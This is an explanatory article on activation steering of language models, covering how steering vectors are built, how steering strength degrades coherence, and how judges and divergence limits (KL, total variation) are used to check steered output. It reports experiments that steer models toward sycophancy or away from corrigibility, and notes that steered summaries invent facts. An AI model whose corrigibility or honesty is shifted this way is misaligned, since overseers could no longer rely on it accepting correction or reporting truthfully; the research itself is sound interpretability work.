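# Keeping Steered Language Model Output Coherent: Divergence Limits and the Checks They Need

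## What activation steering changes in a language model

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word, as it generates text. The model's trained weights stay the same. A researcher finds a direction in activation space associated with a behaviour, such as agreeing with the user or sounding cheerful, and shifts the activations along it. A small shift may have no visible effect and a large one can ruin the text, so much of the practical work is finding a strength in between and checking that the output is still usable.

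### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated logits. This gives probabilities that sum to 1, called the next-token distribution.

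Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token distribution is. Its formula is H = −Σ p log p, summed over all tokens, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of log 4, about 1.39 nats. If one token is almost certain, as after "The capital of France is", entropy is close to zero.

A decoding method then chooses a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely tail (nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total). The decoding method affects how much steering changes the output. If steering moves two leading tokens from 0.60 and 0.30 to 0.50 and 0.40, greedy decoding still picks the same token, while sampling picks a different one about one time in ten. The chosen token is added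 to the text and the model runs again.

### The residual stream and the steering vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a web series about how these networks work inside, describes the design as a running sum. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. An attention layer brings in information from earlier positions and adds its result to the vector. An MLP layer then processes each position separately and adds its own result. Together, the two layers form a block, and the running vector that every layer reads and adds to is the residual stream. After the last block, an "unembedding" step converts the stream into logits. Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model that steering researchers still use, has 32 blocks and a stream of 4,096 numbers per token (Raj, *How Far Can You Steer?*, 2026).

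Steering adds one more term to the sum. At a chosen layer,

h′ = h + αv

where h is the residual stream, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. At α = 0 the model is untouched, and a negative α pushes the other way.

Where does v come from? Papers from 2026 still build on a recipe called Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). It starts from questions with two possible answers. One of them asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, where (A) is yes and (B) is no. For the behaviour "corrigibility", a willingness to accept correction, (A) is the positive answer. The researcher makes two copies of the prompt, ends one with A and the other with B, runs both through the model, and records the residual stream at one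 layer, at the position of the answer letter. Subtracting the second record from the first gives one difference. Averaging over N questions gives the vector:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(question, positive answer) − h(question, negative answer)]

The two copies differ only in their last token, so subtracting their activations largely cancels out the subject of the question. Averaging over hundreds of questions then reduces the influence of any single question's peculiarities.

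Panickssery and colleagues added a multiple of v at every token position after the user's prompt during generation. In one example, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. When they added a sycophancy vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat with a multiplier of 2, the model called this a great idea. With a multiplier of −2, it objected to the sugar and calories and recommended a balanced diet.

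The results varied more than the example suggests. On test questions in the 13-billion-parameter version, a multiplier of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and −1 lowered it to 0.45. Steering barely changed the average probability of the sycophantic answer, which was 0.63 unsteered, 0.60 with the vector added, and 0.56 with it subtracted. Effects also vary by prompt, and on some prompts steering has the opposite of its intended effect. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that a vector is more reliable when the individual differences averaged to make it point in similar directions. This makes sense, since an average of differences that point in many directions represents none of them well.

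Researchers can also get directions from methods other than difference of means. For a classifier direction, they train a linear classifier to tell positive activations from negative ones and take the direction along which it separates them. A sparse-autoencoder feature is a direction chosen from a large dictionary, which a second network learns by rebuilding activations from a few dictionary entries at a time. For a trained vector, the researcher adjusts v by gradient descent until the steered model produces the wanted text.

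### One addition, followed to the output

Suppose the addition happens at block 13 of 32. Block 14 receives h + αv where it would have received h, computes a somewhat different update from it, and adds that update to the stream. Block 15 receives the original push together with block 14's altered update, and so on up. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the stream at the last layer as

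h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) collects everything the later blocks added. The vector therefore reaches the output by a direct route, carried along unchanged in the sum, and by an indirect one, through what the later blocks made of it. The model then normalises the result, which means rescaling it to a standard size, and compares it with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. Tokens whose stored vectors point along v gain score by the direct route. The indirect route has no such simple description. Softmax turns the scores into the steered next-token distribution.

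The decoder picks a token from that distribution and adds it to the context the model uses for the next step, when CAA adds the vector again. The text already written also influences what follows, independently of the vector. When Panickssery and colleagues fixed the answer letter and let the model continue, it typically went on to justify that answer, even where it would normally have disagreed. So a reply that opens with "great idea" tends to stay agreeable partly because of how it opened. A badly chosen token affects later tokens in the same way, and at high steering strengths this feedback can contribute to collapse, a breakdown such as endless repetition.

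### Why strength has no common unit

An α of 2 can't be interpreted without knowing the length of v and the length of the stream it is added to, and both vary. In the common transformer design, the stream is a plain sum of all earlier layer outputs, so it grows with depth. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that counters this growth by dividing by the square root of the number of layers summed so far, so there is no reason to expect a strength tuned on an ordinary model to carry over to it. According to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), the stream's length also grows with model size, yet researchers conventionally report coefficients in raw units. Panickssery and colleagues equalised the lengths of their vectors across behaviours but not across layers, and acknowledged that this could have skewed their choice of the best layer.

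The usual fix is to state steering strength as a ratio. Raj divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of the unsteered residual stream at that layer and reports the result beside the raw α. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) defines α as a ratio to the current activation's length, so α = 0.5 adds a vector half as long.

The two conventions are easy to confuse, but the same α produces very different changes under each. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of emotional steering in a model that handles images and text, reports stream norms of roughly 244 to 391 at the three layers it considered, against 33 to 59 for the steering directions. Setting α = 1 in units of the direction adds a vector about a seventh as long as the stream vector. Setting α = 1 in units of the stream adds a vector as long as the stream vector itself, about seven times larger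 than any contrast in the data, and the paper predicted that this would produce degenerate text.

I would not read too much into the ratio either, one is tempted to add, and there is evidence for the caution.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) steers with sparse-autoencoder features and scales the push with the norm of the residual stream. In a 2-billion-parameter model, that norm was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients therefore pushed about 2.5 times harder at layer 24, and coherence collapsed there. Expressing each push as a ratio to the norm makes sizes comparable across layers, but equal ratios at two layers may not do equal damage.

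### How the probabilities respond as strength grows

Taimeskhanov and colleagues present what they describe as the first theoretical analysis of steering strength. They get exact results by simplifying heavily. A concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, which they concede is unrealistic, and a token's probability depends only on whether the context shares its concept. They replace the transformer with one freely adjustable vector per context and a linear step from that vector to the logits, with no later layers or normalisation. The model also reproduces the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

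Under these assumptions, steering with a difference-of-means vector multiplies each token's probability p(z) by exp(αM(z)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M(z) is token z's average log probability in the positive contexts minus its average log probability in the negative ones. It is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for the rest.

An invented case shows what follows. Four tokens could complete "The weather today is", and the vector pushes towards joy.

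| Token | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | −1 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| mild | 0 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| lovely | 1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| glorious | 2 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Entropy (nats) | | 0.93 | 1.29 | 1.20 | 0.46 |

Steering harder towards joy eventually makes "lovely" less likely, even though it is a joyful word. A token gains probability only while its M exceeds the average M of the distribution, and that average rises as α grows. "Mild" drops below the average first, then "lovely", until "glorious" has nearly all the probability. The paper's main result is that most tokens rise to a peak and then decline, tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it, and only the tokens with the highest M keep rising. At intermediate strengths, the concept is prominent and several words still have a reasonable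 chance of being chosen.

The total probability of the target concept's tokens rises along an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. The paper's text states that some of the other concepts return to their unsteered level at extreme strengths, but its formula and proof show that their probability goes to zero.

Cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that a model gives to the actual next tokens of a text, grows with the square of α near zero. In the invented case, it rises by about 0.0025 nats at α = 0.1 and 0.010 at α = 0.2, so the first small push adds very little and each further push of the same size adds more. The paper concludes that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. That conclusion depends on the perfect-fit assumption, since any change to a perfect predictor makes it worse by definition.

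The proven result for real transformers is narrower. Because each block normalises its input, R(α) stays bounded while αv grows without limit. At very large strengths, the logits therefore depend only on v, and the prompt no longer affects the output.

Tests of these predictions covered twelve concepts and eleven models, from a one-layer network of 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. The predicted rise and fall of token probabilities appeared across models, though in early layers the tokens involved often had little to do with the concept. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero steering strength and levelled off at large strengths. The S-curve prediction was less reliable, "more often true than false" according to the appendix. In some cases, punctuation became the most likely token and the concept disappeared from the text.

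The S-curve is based on another language model's judgments of whether each completion expressed the concept. That model was instructed to accept any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense, so unreadable text can score high on the curve.

Panickssery and colleagues had found the same limit in practice. They kept to a smaller range of multipliers because larger ones made open-ended answers worse, as judged by both human readers and GPT-4. Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose first ruling out strengths at which the output visibly degenerates, then choosing the one that expresses the concept most without exceeding a fixed loss of quality. The difficulty is deciding how to measure that loss so that the behaviour shifts as far as possible while the text stays usable.

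## What counts as coherent output, and how steered text loses it

Panickssery and colleagues saw that large multipliers spoiled their model's answers, but text can go bad in several ways. For steering, coherent output has four properties: it is fluent, it makes sense from one sentence to the next, it responds to the prompt, and it can serve the user's purpose. Steering can damage any one of these while leaving the rest nearly intact, so a test for one property may miss damage to another, and a single quality score often doesn't show which one was damaged.

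### Four properties, failing one at a time

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards cheerfulness while it answers quiz questions, and a program collects each answer by reading the letter at the end of the reply. One question is "What is the capital of Australia?", and the options are (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra and (C) Melbourne. Each of the invented replies below lacks exactly one of the four properties.

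| Missing property | Reply |
|---|---|
| Fluency | "Canberra it capital is the, happy middle of between Sydney and Melbourne for choose. Answer: B" |
| Sense across sentences | "The capital is Canberra, a happy compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. Canberra has never been the capital. Answer: B" |
| Response to the prompt | "Koalas sleep for most of the day, which sounds lovely. They live on eucalyptus leaves. Answer: B" |
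| Usability for the task | "It's Canberra, a happy compromise between Sydney and Melbourne!" |

The koala reply counts as usable only because the program reads nothing except the letter. In most real tasks, a reply that ignores the prompt is also useless. Usability also depends on who is asking, since the last reply would satisfy a friend but the program can't use it. When the task calls for truth, a reply must be true to be usable. An editor couldn't print a summary that adds a pleasant event missing from the article, even if the summary reads well, is consistent and stays on topic.

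Each property takes different evidence to check. A judge can assess fluency from a single sentence but needs the whole reply to find contradictions. Judging whether the reply responds to the prompt requires seeing the prompt, and judging whether it is usable requires knowing the task and often the source text or the right answer too. A judge who sees only the reply therefore can't assess responsiveness or usability.

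### Asking a language model for the scores

Reading thousands of steered replies is slow, so researchers commonly give the job to an LLM judge, a language model that scores each reply against a written rubric. One widely used rubric comes from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for comparing steering methods. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, applied it with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as the judge. It gave each reply a whole-number score from 0 to 2 on three scales:

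- concept: 0 if the target concept is absent, 1 if the reply mentions it, 2 if the reply clearly incorporates it;
- instruction: whether the reply addresses what the user asked;
- fluency: whether the reply is coherent English.

The concepts are short descriptions such as "terms related to connections in electrical circuits", and the instructions are unrelated to them. A good steered reply must therefore mention electrical connections while still answering, say, a question about cooking.

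A harmonic mean can combine the scores. For n scores, it is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals, or zero if any score is zero. A reply that scores 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency has a harmonic mean of 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, a little below its ordinary average of 1.67. If fluency falls to 0, the harmonic mean is 0, while the ordinary average is still 1.33 even though the text is unreadable.

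A good reply with no trace of the concept also gets 0. The three-way mean is a fair measure of whether steering worked overall, but a 0 can mean either that the steered model broke down or that steering barely affected it. Castillo and colleagues reported the concept score separately and used the harmonic mean of only instruction and fluency to measure how much steering degraded the replies. On that measure, the reply with instruction 2 and fluency 1 scores 1.33.

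They also computed the harmonic mean for each reply before averaging over replies, and the order matters. Suppose one reply scores 2 for fluency and 0 for relevance, and another scores 0 for fluency and 2 for relevance. Averaging each scale first gives 1 on both, and so a harmonic mean of 1, even though neither reply is any good. Computing the harmonic mean for each reply first gives the correct result of 0.

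The rubric doesn't fully cover the four properties. Its fluency scale combines grammar and sense across sentences into one number. No scale covers usability, so a reply with an invented fact or a missing answer letter can score full marks. Castillo and colleagues also capped replies at 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, so their scores would miss looping that starts in the third paragraph.

### A rising concept score in unreadable text

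Castillo and colleagues were promoting a rival to steering vectors, a model they trained from the start to accept steering signals through a separate channel. Their steering-vector baselines used AxBench's default settings, and better tuning might have improved them. Still, the researchers published results for the full sweep over steering strengths, which are the clearest illustration I know that a concept score is not enough on its own.

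They took Pythia-2.8B, a small open model from 2023, and fine-tuned it to hold conversations. For each of 100 concepts, they built a difference-of-means vector at layer 25 of 32 and generated ten replies at each of twelve strengths. Each strength is the factor in the table times the largest activation along the vector's direction in the examples used to build the vector. "Quality" is the harmonic mean of the instruction and fluency scores. Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B are newer models of similar size with far more training.

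| Factor | Pythia concept | Pythia quality | Qwen concept | Qwen quality | SmolLM3 concept | SmolLM3 quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 1.44 | 0.29 | 1.77 | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.31 | 1.78 | 0.32 | 1.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.77 | 0.34 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 1.47 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 1.11 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

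Between factors 0.2 and 0.4, Pythia's concept score rises from 0.50 to 0.82, while quality falls from 1.01 to 0.25. Looking only at the concept score would make the stronger steering seem like a success. The lowest harmonic mean a reply can get without a zero is 1, so an average of 0.25 means that at least three quarters of the replies scored zero on instruction or fluency. At factor 6, at least 97 per cent of replies did, yet the concept score is at its highest. The judge was finding concept words in incoherent text, much as the judge in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiments accepted a related word inside a meaningless sentence.

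The concept score doesn't reliably rise as text breaks down. In SmolLM3, it peaks and then drops to 0.27 at factor 6, slightly below its unsteered value. A score of about 0.3 can therefore come from either unsteered text or incoherent steered text.

Scoring the properties separately shows that steered text can lose one and keep another. When Castillo and colleagues steered Pythia at factor 6 along a classifier direction instead of a difference of means, the judge's scores averaged 1.54 for instruction and only 0.36 for fluency. The replies mostly stayed on the question, but their English was badly broken. Steering barely raised the concept score, from 0.26 unsteered to 0.38.

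Pythia is a weak model and may not be typical. The Qwen columns show less quality lost for the concept gained, with a concept score of 0.61 at a quality of 1.47. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, found a smaller loss still in models that produce both text and images. They raised the steering strength until the output broke down. The effect on text peaked about 40 per cent of the way along that range, where fluency was still about three quarters of its unsteered level. However, their test was easier to pass, because a judge only had to pick which of two texts, one steered and one unsteered, seemed, for example, happier. A slight shift in mood could therefore count as a full success. On the AxBench scale, a reply gets full marks only if it clearly incorporates the concept, which may take stronger steering.

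### Loops and early stops

A low fluency score gives little idea of what went wrong in the text. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines open-ended replies from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It steers the model with CAA, the difference-of-means recipe described earlier, for seven behaviours relevant to AI alignment. The study distinguishes two types of failure and sets a quantitative criterion for each: repetition collapse, in which the model gets stuck repeating itself, and truncation collapse, in which the reply breaks off too soon.

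Steering can plausibly cause both early stopping and repetition by changing the next-token distribution. A model ends its reply by choosing a special end-of-text token, so if steering raises that token's probability enough, the reply stops early. Repetition can build because a phrase that already appears twice in the context tends to become more likely a third time. The two failures need different detectors. Counting repeated phrases easily catches a loop, but it misses a reply that stops after four sensible words, which contains no repetition and may be perfectly fluent as far as it goes.

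In the study, collapse was abrupt under some conditions, and vulnerability differed between behaviours and between the two directions of steering, so strength alone doesn't predict collapse. A multiplier of 2 that is safe when steering one behaviour may break the output when steering another, and coherent output at +2 doesn't show that −2 is safe.

The weather example from the previous section suggests one reason for the asymmetry. Steering towards joy at α = 2 left the distribution with an entropy of 1.20 nats. At α = −2, the same formula gives "cold" 93 per cent of the probability and lowers the entropy to 0.25 nats. The two pushes are equally large, but the first moves probability away from "cold", which was already the most likely word, while the second adds to it. There was little reason to expect symmetry, though real models are more complicated than this example and the study's evidence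 covers only one model and one steering method.

Because quality can drop abruptly, testing only widely spaced steering strengths is also risky. In the Pythia results, more than half of the total quality loss occurs between two neighbouring settings, 0.2 and 0.4, and the table doesn't show whether any strength between them is usable. The same study reports that steering only the early tokens of a reply reduces collapse and keeps the intended effect.

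### Invented facts in summaries

Summaries give a stricter test of usability because they can be compared with their source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered thirteen models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They built difference-of-means vectors from 100 pairs of contrasting texts and used them at multipliers from −5 to 5 to shift the summaries' sentiment, topic, readability or toxicity. For most settings, they generated summaries of 250 documents.

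They measured each summary's quality by itself, using perplexity and a count of distinct word pairs, and against a reference summary, using scores such as ROUGE for overlap in wording and BERTScore for similarity in meaning. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model steered on sentiment, the reference-based scores held steady at multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5 and worsened outside that range. With the toxicity vector, they dropped substantially at multipliers above 1. Across all the models, multipliers beyond 2 in either direction substantially damaged quality, though larger models withstood stronger steering.

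Reading the summaries showed that, as steering strength grew, the models first invented facts that suited the steering. Steering towards positive sentiment sometimes added happy events that the source never mentioned, and steering towards negative sentiment added grim ones. Steering sentiment caused this more often than steering readability. At still higher strengths, the summaries broke down into repeated words associated with the steering direction.

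Fluency checks can miss the invented facts because they appear while the text still reads well. A fabricated happy event is grammatical, fits the sentences around it and concerns the right article, so an AxBench-style judge that never sees the source has no basis for marking it down. The summaries may therefore be wrong well before a check detects repetition. Braun and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They identified the inventions from examples and acknowledge that their automatic scores can miss subtle ones.

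In one of the paper's published examples, a summary of an article on the American debt ceiling subtly changes meaning. In the neutral summary, the president of the World Bank warned of a global economic disaster unless the country found a plan to raise its debt limit. A model steered and prompted towards complex language stated as fact that the United States "is precipitating a global economic calamity". The paper presents this as a change of style that keeps the core of the story, but the steered version drops the condition from the warning. It also uses "precipitating", "precipitate" or "precipitous" four times in a few lines, which looks like a mild case of the repetition that comes later. Because the prompt also asked for complex language, steering may not be the only cause of these changes.

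A user can ask for a cheerful summary in the prompt instead of steering the model. On news articles with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the average sentiment score was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with an encouraging one. Steering gave 0.20 at a multiplier of 1 and 0.79 at 2. Steering could therefore raise sentiment much more than prompting, at least in a small model. In larger models the two methods were about equal. Prompting had a negligible effect on text quality, so there is little reason to accept the risks of steering when prompting changes the text enough.

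Combining prompting and steering gave the strongest control. With Gemma 12B, a prompt plus a steering multiplier of 0.5 shifted sentiment about as far as steering alone did at 1.5. The combination also increased the damage to the text, most clearly at multipliers beyond 1, so its advantage is that it achieves the same effect with a smaller multiplier. Braun and colleagues also tried not adding the steering vector at any token where the activations were already further in the desired direction than the average positive example. This improved quality and weakened control, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between summaries.

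### Wrong answers and missing answers

Multiple-choice questions make usability easy to measure because each has a known right answer. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user types a goal such as "be funny". The tool generates examples that do and don't fit the goal, finds sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each feature.

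Sprejer and colleagues wrote 14 steering goals. Ten were harmless styles, such as "concise and direct", and four were related to safety, such as "misleading and ambiguous". They paired every goal with 171 questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, using three from each of its 57 subjects. The models had to reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o-mini scored the reasoning for coherence on a 5-point scale and for how well it met the steering goal, here called behaviour.

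| | No steering | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B: behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Llama 8B: coherence | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Llama 8B: accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B: behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Llama 70B: coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Llama 70B: accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered average accuracy by about 18 percentage points on the smaller model and about 12 on the larger one, but the effect varied widely between goals. On the 8B model, steering towards "concise" left accuracy at 60.8 per cent, while steering towards "educational" cut it to 24.7 per cent, about the score expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Steering towards "humorous" lowered coherence to 1.4.

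The paper takes the prompting column as evidence that the damage comes from the steering mechanism and not from the goals themselves. The column gives this some support, since the same goals did no harm when the researchers put them in the prompt. But prompting also changed behaviour very little, raising the behaviour score by 0.20 on the small model and 0.02 on the large one, against 0.56 and 0.48 for Auto Steer. A fairer test would compare the methods at an equal shift in behaviour. The results don't allow this comparison, because Auto Steer chose its own steering strengths and the researchers didn't test a range of them. The Pythia and summarisation results suggest that a weaker setting might have kept more of the accuracy but reduced the effect on behaviour.

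Combining the prompt with Auto Steer improved all three scores on the 8B model compared with Auto Steer alone, which fits Braun and colleagues' experience. On the 70B model, the combination recovered some quality but lost some of the behaviour. The paper's introduction gives the combined method's median coherence as about 2 for both models. That can't be right for the 70B model, because its average in the results table is 4.41, and the average could not exceed 3.5 if half the scores were 2 or lower.

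Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it lacked a valid answer tag, and they noticed that missing tags went together with incoherent text. A model that could have answered correctly but didn't state its answer in the required form got the same mark as one that chose the wrong option. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from missing tags, and the overall figures don't separate these from wrong choices. The scoring rule probably also strengthens the link they found between coherence and accuracy. Replies with coherence near 1 were right 30 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with 70 to 90 per cent for replies with coherence 5.

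Even so, the correlation between coherence and correctness across individual replies was only about 0.3, so coherence accounts for roughly 9 per cent of the variation in correctness. At the top coherence score, 10 to 30 per cent of answers were still wrong, which makes a coherence judge a poor substitute for checking the answer.

### What readers mean by "comprehensible"

All of these scores depend on judges, so it matters whether people would agree with them. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people for *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They steered a version of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions by adding a vector at every layer, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. They left out higher strengths because these had often badly degraded the text in early trials. Ten people rated the output for each of 19 prompts,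 giving a score from 0 to 7 for every emotion and another for comprehensibility.

Steering worked for five of the emotions. Perceived disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86 and fear from 0.85 to 4.80. Text quality held up to a steering strength of about 0.15, then declined at a rate that depended on the emotion. When the text was steered toward surprise, perceived surprise fell from 1.47 to 1.18, and text quality declined about as steeply as for any other emotion. Some vectors therefore reduce coherence without producing the intended emotion.

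Participants received a one-sentence instruction to rate the text's emotions and comprehensibility, with no definition of "comprehensibility". Diallo and colleagues suspect that some people rated grammar and awkward repetition while others marked down text that was dense or abstract. A grammatical but self-contradictory text might score 6 from one reader and 2 from another, even though both followed the instruction. The instruction also did not mention whether the text responded to its prompt.

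The automatic judge had much clearer instructions than the human raters, so their ratings partly measured different things. The judge was the same model that had generated the text. Its instructions defined the scale by clarity and logical coherence, with "an angry cup of coffee" as an example of nonsense. They also called for rating sentences, which makes contradictions between sentences hard to detect.

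The average correlation of 0.776 between human and automatic ratings is for emotional intensity, though the paper's abstract reports it as strong agreement on quality. It averages one correlation per emotion, from 0.985 for disgust down to 0.157 for surprise. Each correlation compares average scores at eight steering strengths, and this averaging removes most of the disagreement over individual texts. The abstract's reliability figures, 0.71 to 0.87, also describe emotion ratings. They are for ratings averaged over ten people and exclude surprise, which reached only 0.28. A single rater's reliability was between 0.24 and 0.43 for the other five emotions.

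The curves for human and automatic comprehensibility scores begin to fall at about the same steering strength, and the emotions rank in a similar order on both. This supports using an automatic judge to find roughly where quality starts to decline, but it is much weaker support for trusting the judge's score on any particular reply.

Castillo and colleagues did compare scores reply by reply. Three people rated 150 replies on the AxBench scales without seeing the judge's ratings.

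| Scale | Judge and human gave the same score | Two humans gave the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 60.0% | 54.4% |
| Instruction | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| Fluency | 42.0% | 58.8% |

Castillo and colleagues are generous to the judge on fluency when they conclude that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The human raters gave 88 replies the top score of 2, and the judge gave 73 of those a 1. A 1 for fluency from this judge therefore often means text that a person would find entirely fluent, and an average near 1 doesn't indicate half-broken English. The judge's zeros look more trustworthy, though there were only nine. People gave five of those replies a 0 and the other four a 1. This is reassuring about the Pythia sweep, where the fall in quality came from a large number of zeros.

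On instruction the judge erred the other way, scoring too leniently. Of the 22 replies that the human raters found failed to address the instruction, the judge gave a zero to one and full marks to ten. The human raters were also inconsistent. Their 35 per cent agreement was no better than the roughly 39 per cent expected if they had scored at random with the same overall mix of 0s, 1s and 2s. On this evidence, whether a reply responds to its prompt is the property that judges and people score least reliably, though it sounds like the easiest of the four to recognise.

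## Limiting how far the steered model diverges from the unsteered one

Another safeguard applies before the decoder picks each token, whereas a judge scores only the finished reply. Researchers run the model on the same text with and without steering and compare the two next-token distributions. The unsteered model writes well, so they hope a steered model with similar probabilities will too. The comparison requires no judge or knowledge of the task, but it does require a definition of "similar", and the standard definitions can give very different results for the same change.

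### KL divergence and total variation

Let p(y) be the probability that the unsteered model gives to token y, and q(y) the probability that the steered model gives it. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) comes in two directions:

KL(unsteered‖steered) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

KL(steered‖unsteered) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

KL divergence between the unsteered and steered models can be measured in two directions. Both average the log ratio between a token's two probabilities, but the first weights each token by its unsteered probability and the second by its steered probability. Both are zero when the distributions match, and neither has an upper limit.

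Total variation distance (TV) is simpler:

TV = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

Total variation distance (TV) is the share of probability that steering moves from some tokens to others. It runs from 0 to 1 and is the same whichever model comes first in the comparison. If TV is 0.1, steering has changed the probability of any event, such as "the next word is joyful", by at most 0.1.

Suppose steering raises a nonsense token's probability from 0.000001 to 0.1 and shrinks all the others in proportion. TV is about 0.1. KL(unsteered‖steered) is about 0.105 nats. Almost all of it comes from the other tokens, because the nonsense token has a weight of only one millionth. Each of the others keeps about 0.9 of its former probability, and log(1/0.9) is 0.105. KL(steered‖unsteered) is about 1.06 nats. Here the nonsense token has a weight of 0.1 and a log ratio of log 100,000, or about 11.5, so it contributes 1.15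 nats, and the other tokens subtract about 0.09.

Here is that change beside two others that move the same share of probability.

| Change | KL(unsteered‖steered) | KL(steered‖unsteered) | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token rises from 0.000001 to 0.1 | 0.105 | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| One token falls from 0.1 to 0.000001 | 1.06 | 0.105 | 0.10 |
| Two tokens at 0.5 each move to 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.10 |

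KL(steered‖unsteered) is large when steering introduces something the unsteered model would almost never write, so it is the more sensitive check for nonsense. KL(unsteered‖steered) is large when steering nearly eliminates something the unsteered model would often write. The two values can differ by a factor of ten, so a reported KL is hard to interpret if the paper doesn't give the direction.

Pinsker's inequality connects the measures:

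TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

Pinsker's inequality holds for both directions of KL. For the nonsense token, it limits TV to at most 0.23 using the first direction and 0.73 using the second, both well above the true 0.10. For the two even tokens, the bound is 0.101, which is almost exact. A limit on KL below 2 nats therefore also limits TV. Above 2 nats, the inequality gives no useful bound, because TV can't exceed 1 anyway. A limit on TV doesn't limit KL. If a token's probability falls from 0.1 to exactly zero, TV can be only 0.1, but KL(unsteered‖steered) is infinite.

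Researchers use these measures in three ways. A penalty subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the score an optimiser maximises. With a hard limit, researchers set a maximum divergence and reduce the steering strength until the model stays under it. With a filter, they measure the divergence that several candidate vectors or strengths produce and reject those that make the model diverge too much.

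### Penalties and blending in Plug and Play Language Models

The penalty is older than the steering-vector recipes described so far. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) steered the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 using an attribute model, which scores how well the text fits a goal. For a topic, the score is the log of the total probability of a list of topic words; for sentiment, it comes from a one-layer classifier. For each token, the method takes 3 to 10 small gradient steps on the stored activations from earlier positions to raise the score, then samples from the resulting distribution.

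Left unchecked, such a search soon finds activations that score well and produce unrealistic text. Dathathri and colleagues added two safeguards. The first is a KL penalty on each step, with a coefficient of 0.01, for moving the output distribution away from the unmodified model's. The second blends the two distributions before sampling:

(1/β) q(y)^γ p(y)^(1−γ)

where β rescales the result to sum to 1. At γ = 1 the blend is the steered distribution and at γ = 0 the unsteered one. Values from 0.8 to 0.95 worked well. Because the formula multiplies probabilities, a token with a tiny p(y) stays unlikely even after steering raises it. In the nonsense-token case, blending cuts the token's probability from 0.1 to 0.058 at γ = 0.95 and to 0.011 at γ = 0.8.

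Human raters still noticed a loss of quality with both token-level safeguards in place. On a 5-point scale, fluency fell from 3.60 to 3.39 under topic steering and from 3.54 to 2.79 under sentiment steering. Perplexity, computed by a separate language model, barely changed in the sentiment test (42.1 unsteered, 41.8 steered). Generating several passages, discarding repetitive ones and keeping the one with the best attribute score restored much of the fluency lost in that test, bringing it up to 3.29. It also raised the share of passages with the right sentiment from 39.6 to 73.7 per cent. The ablation has no variant that steers without the safeguards, so their contribution is unclear.

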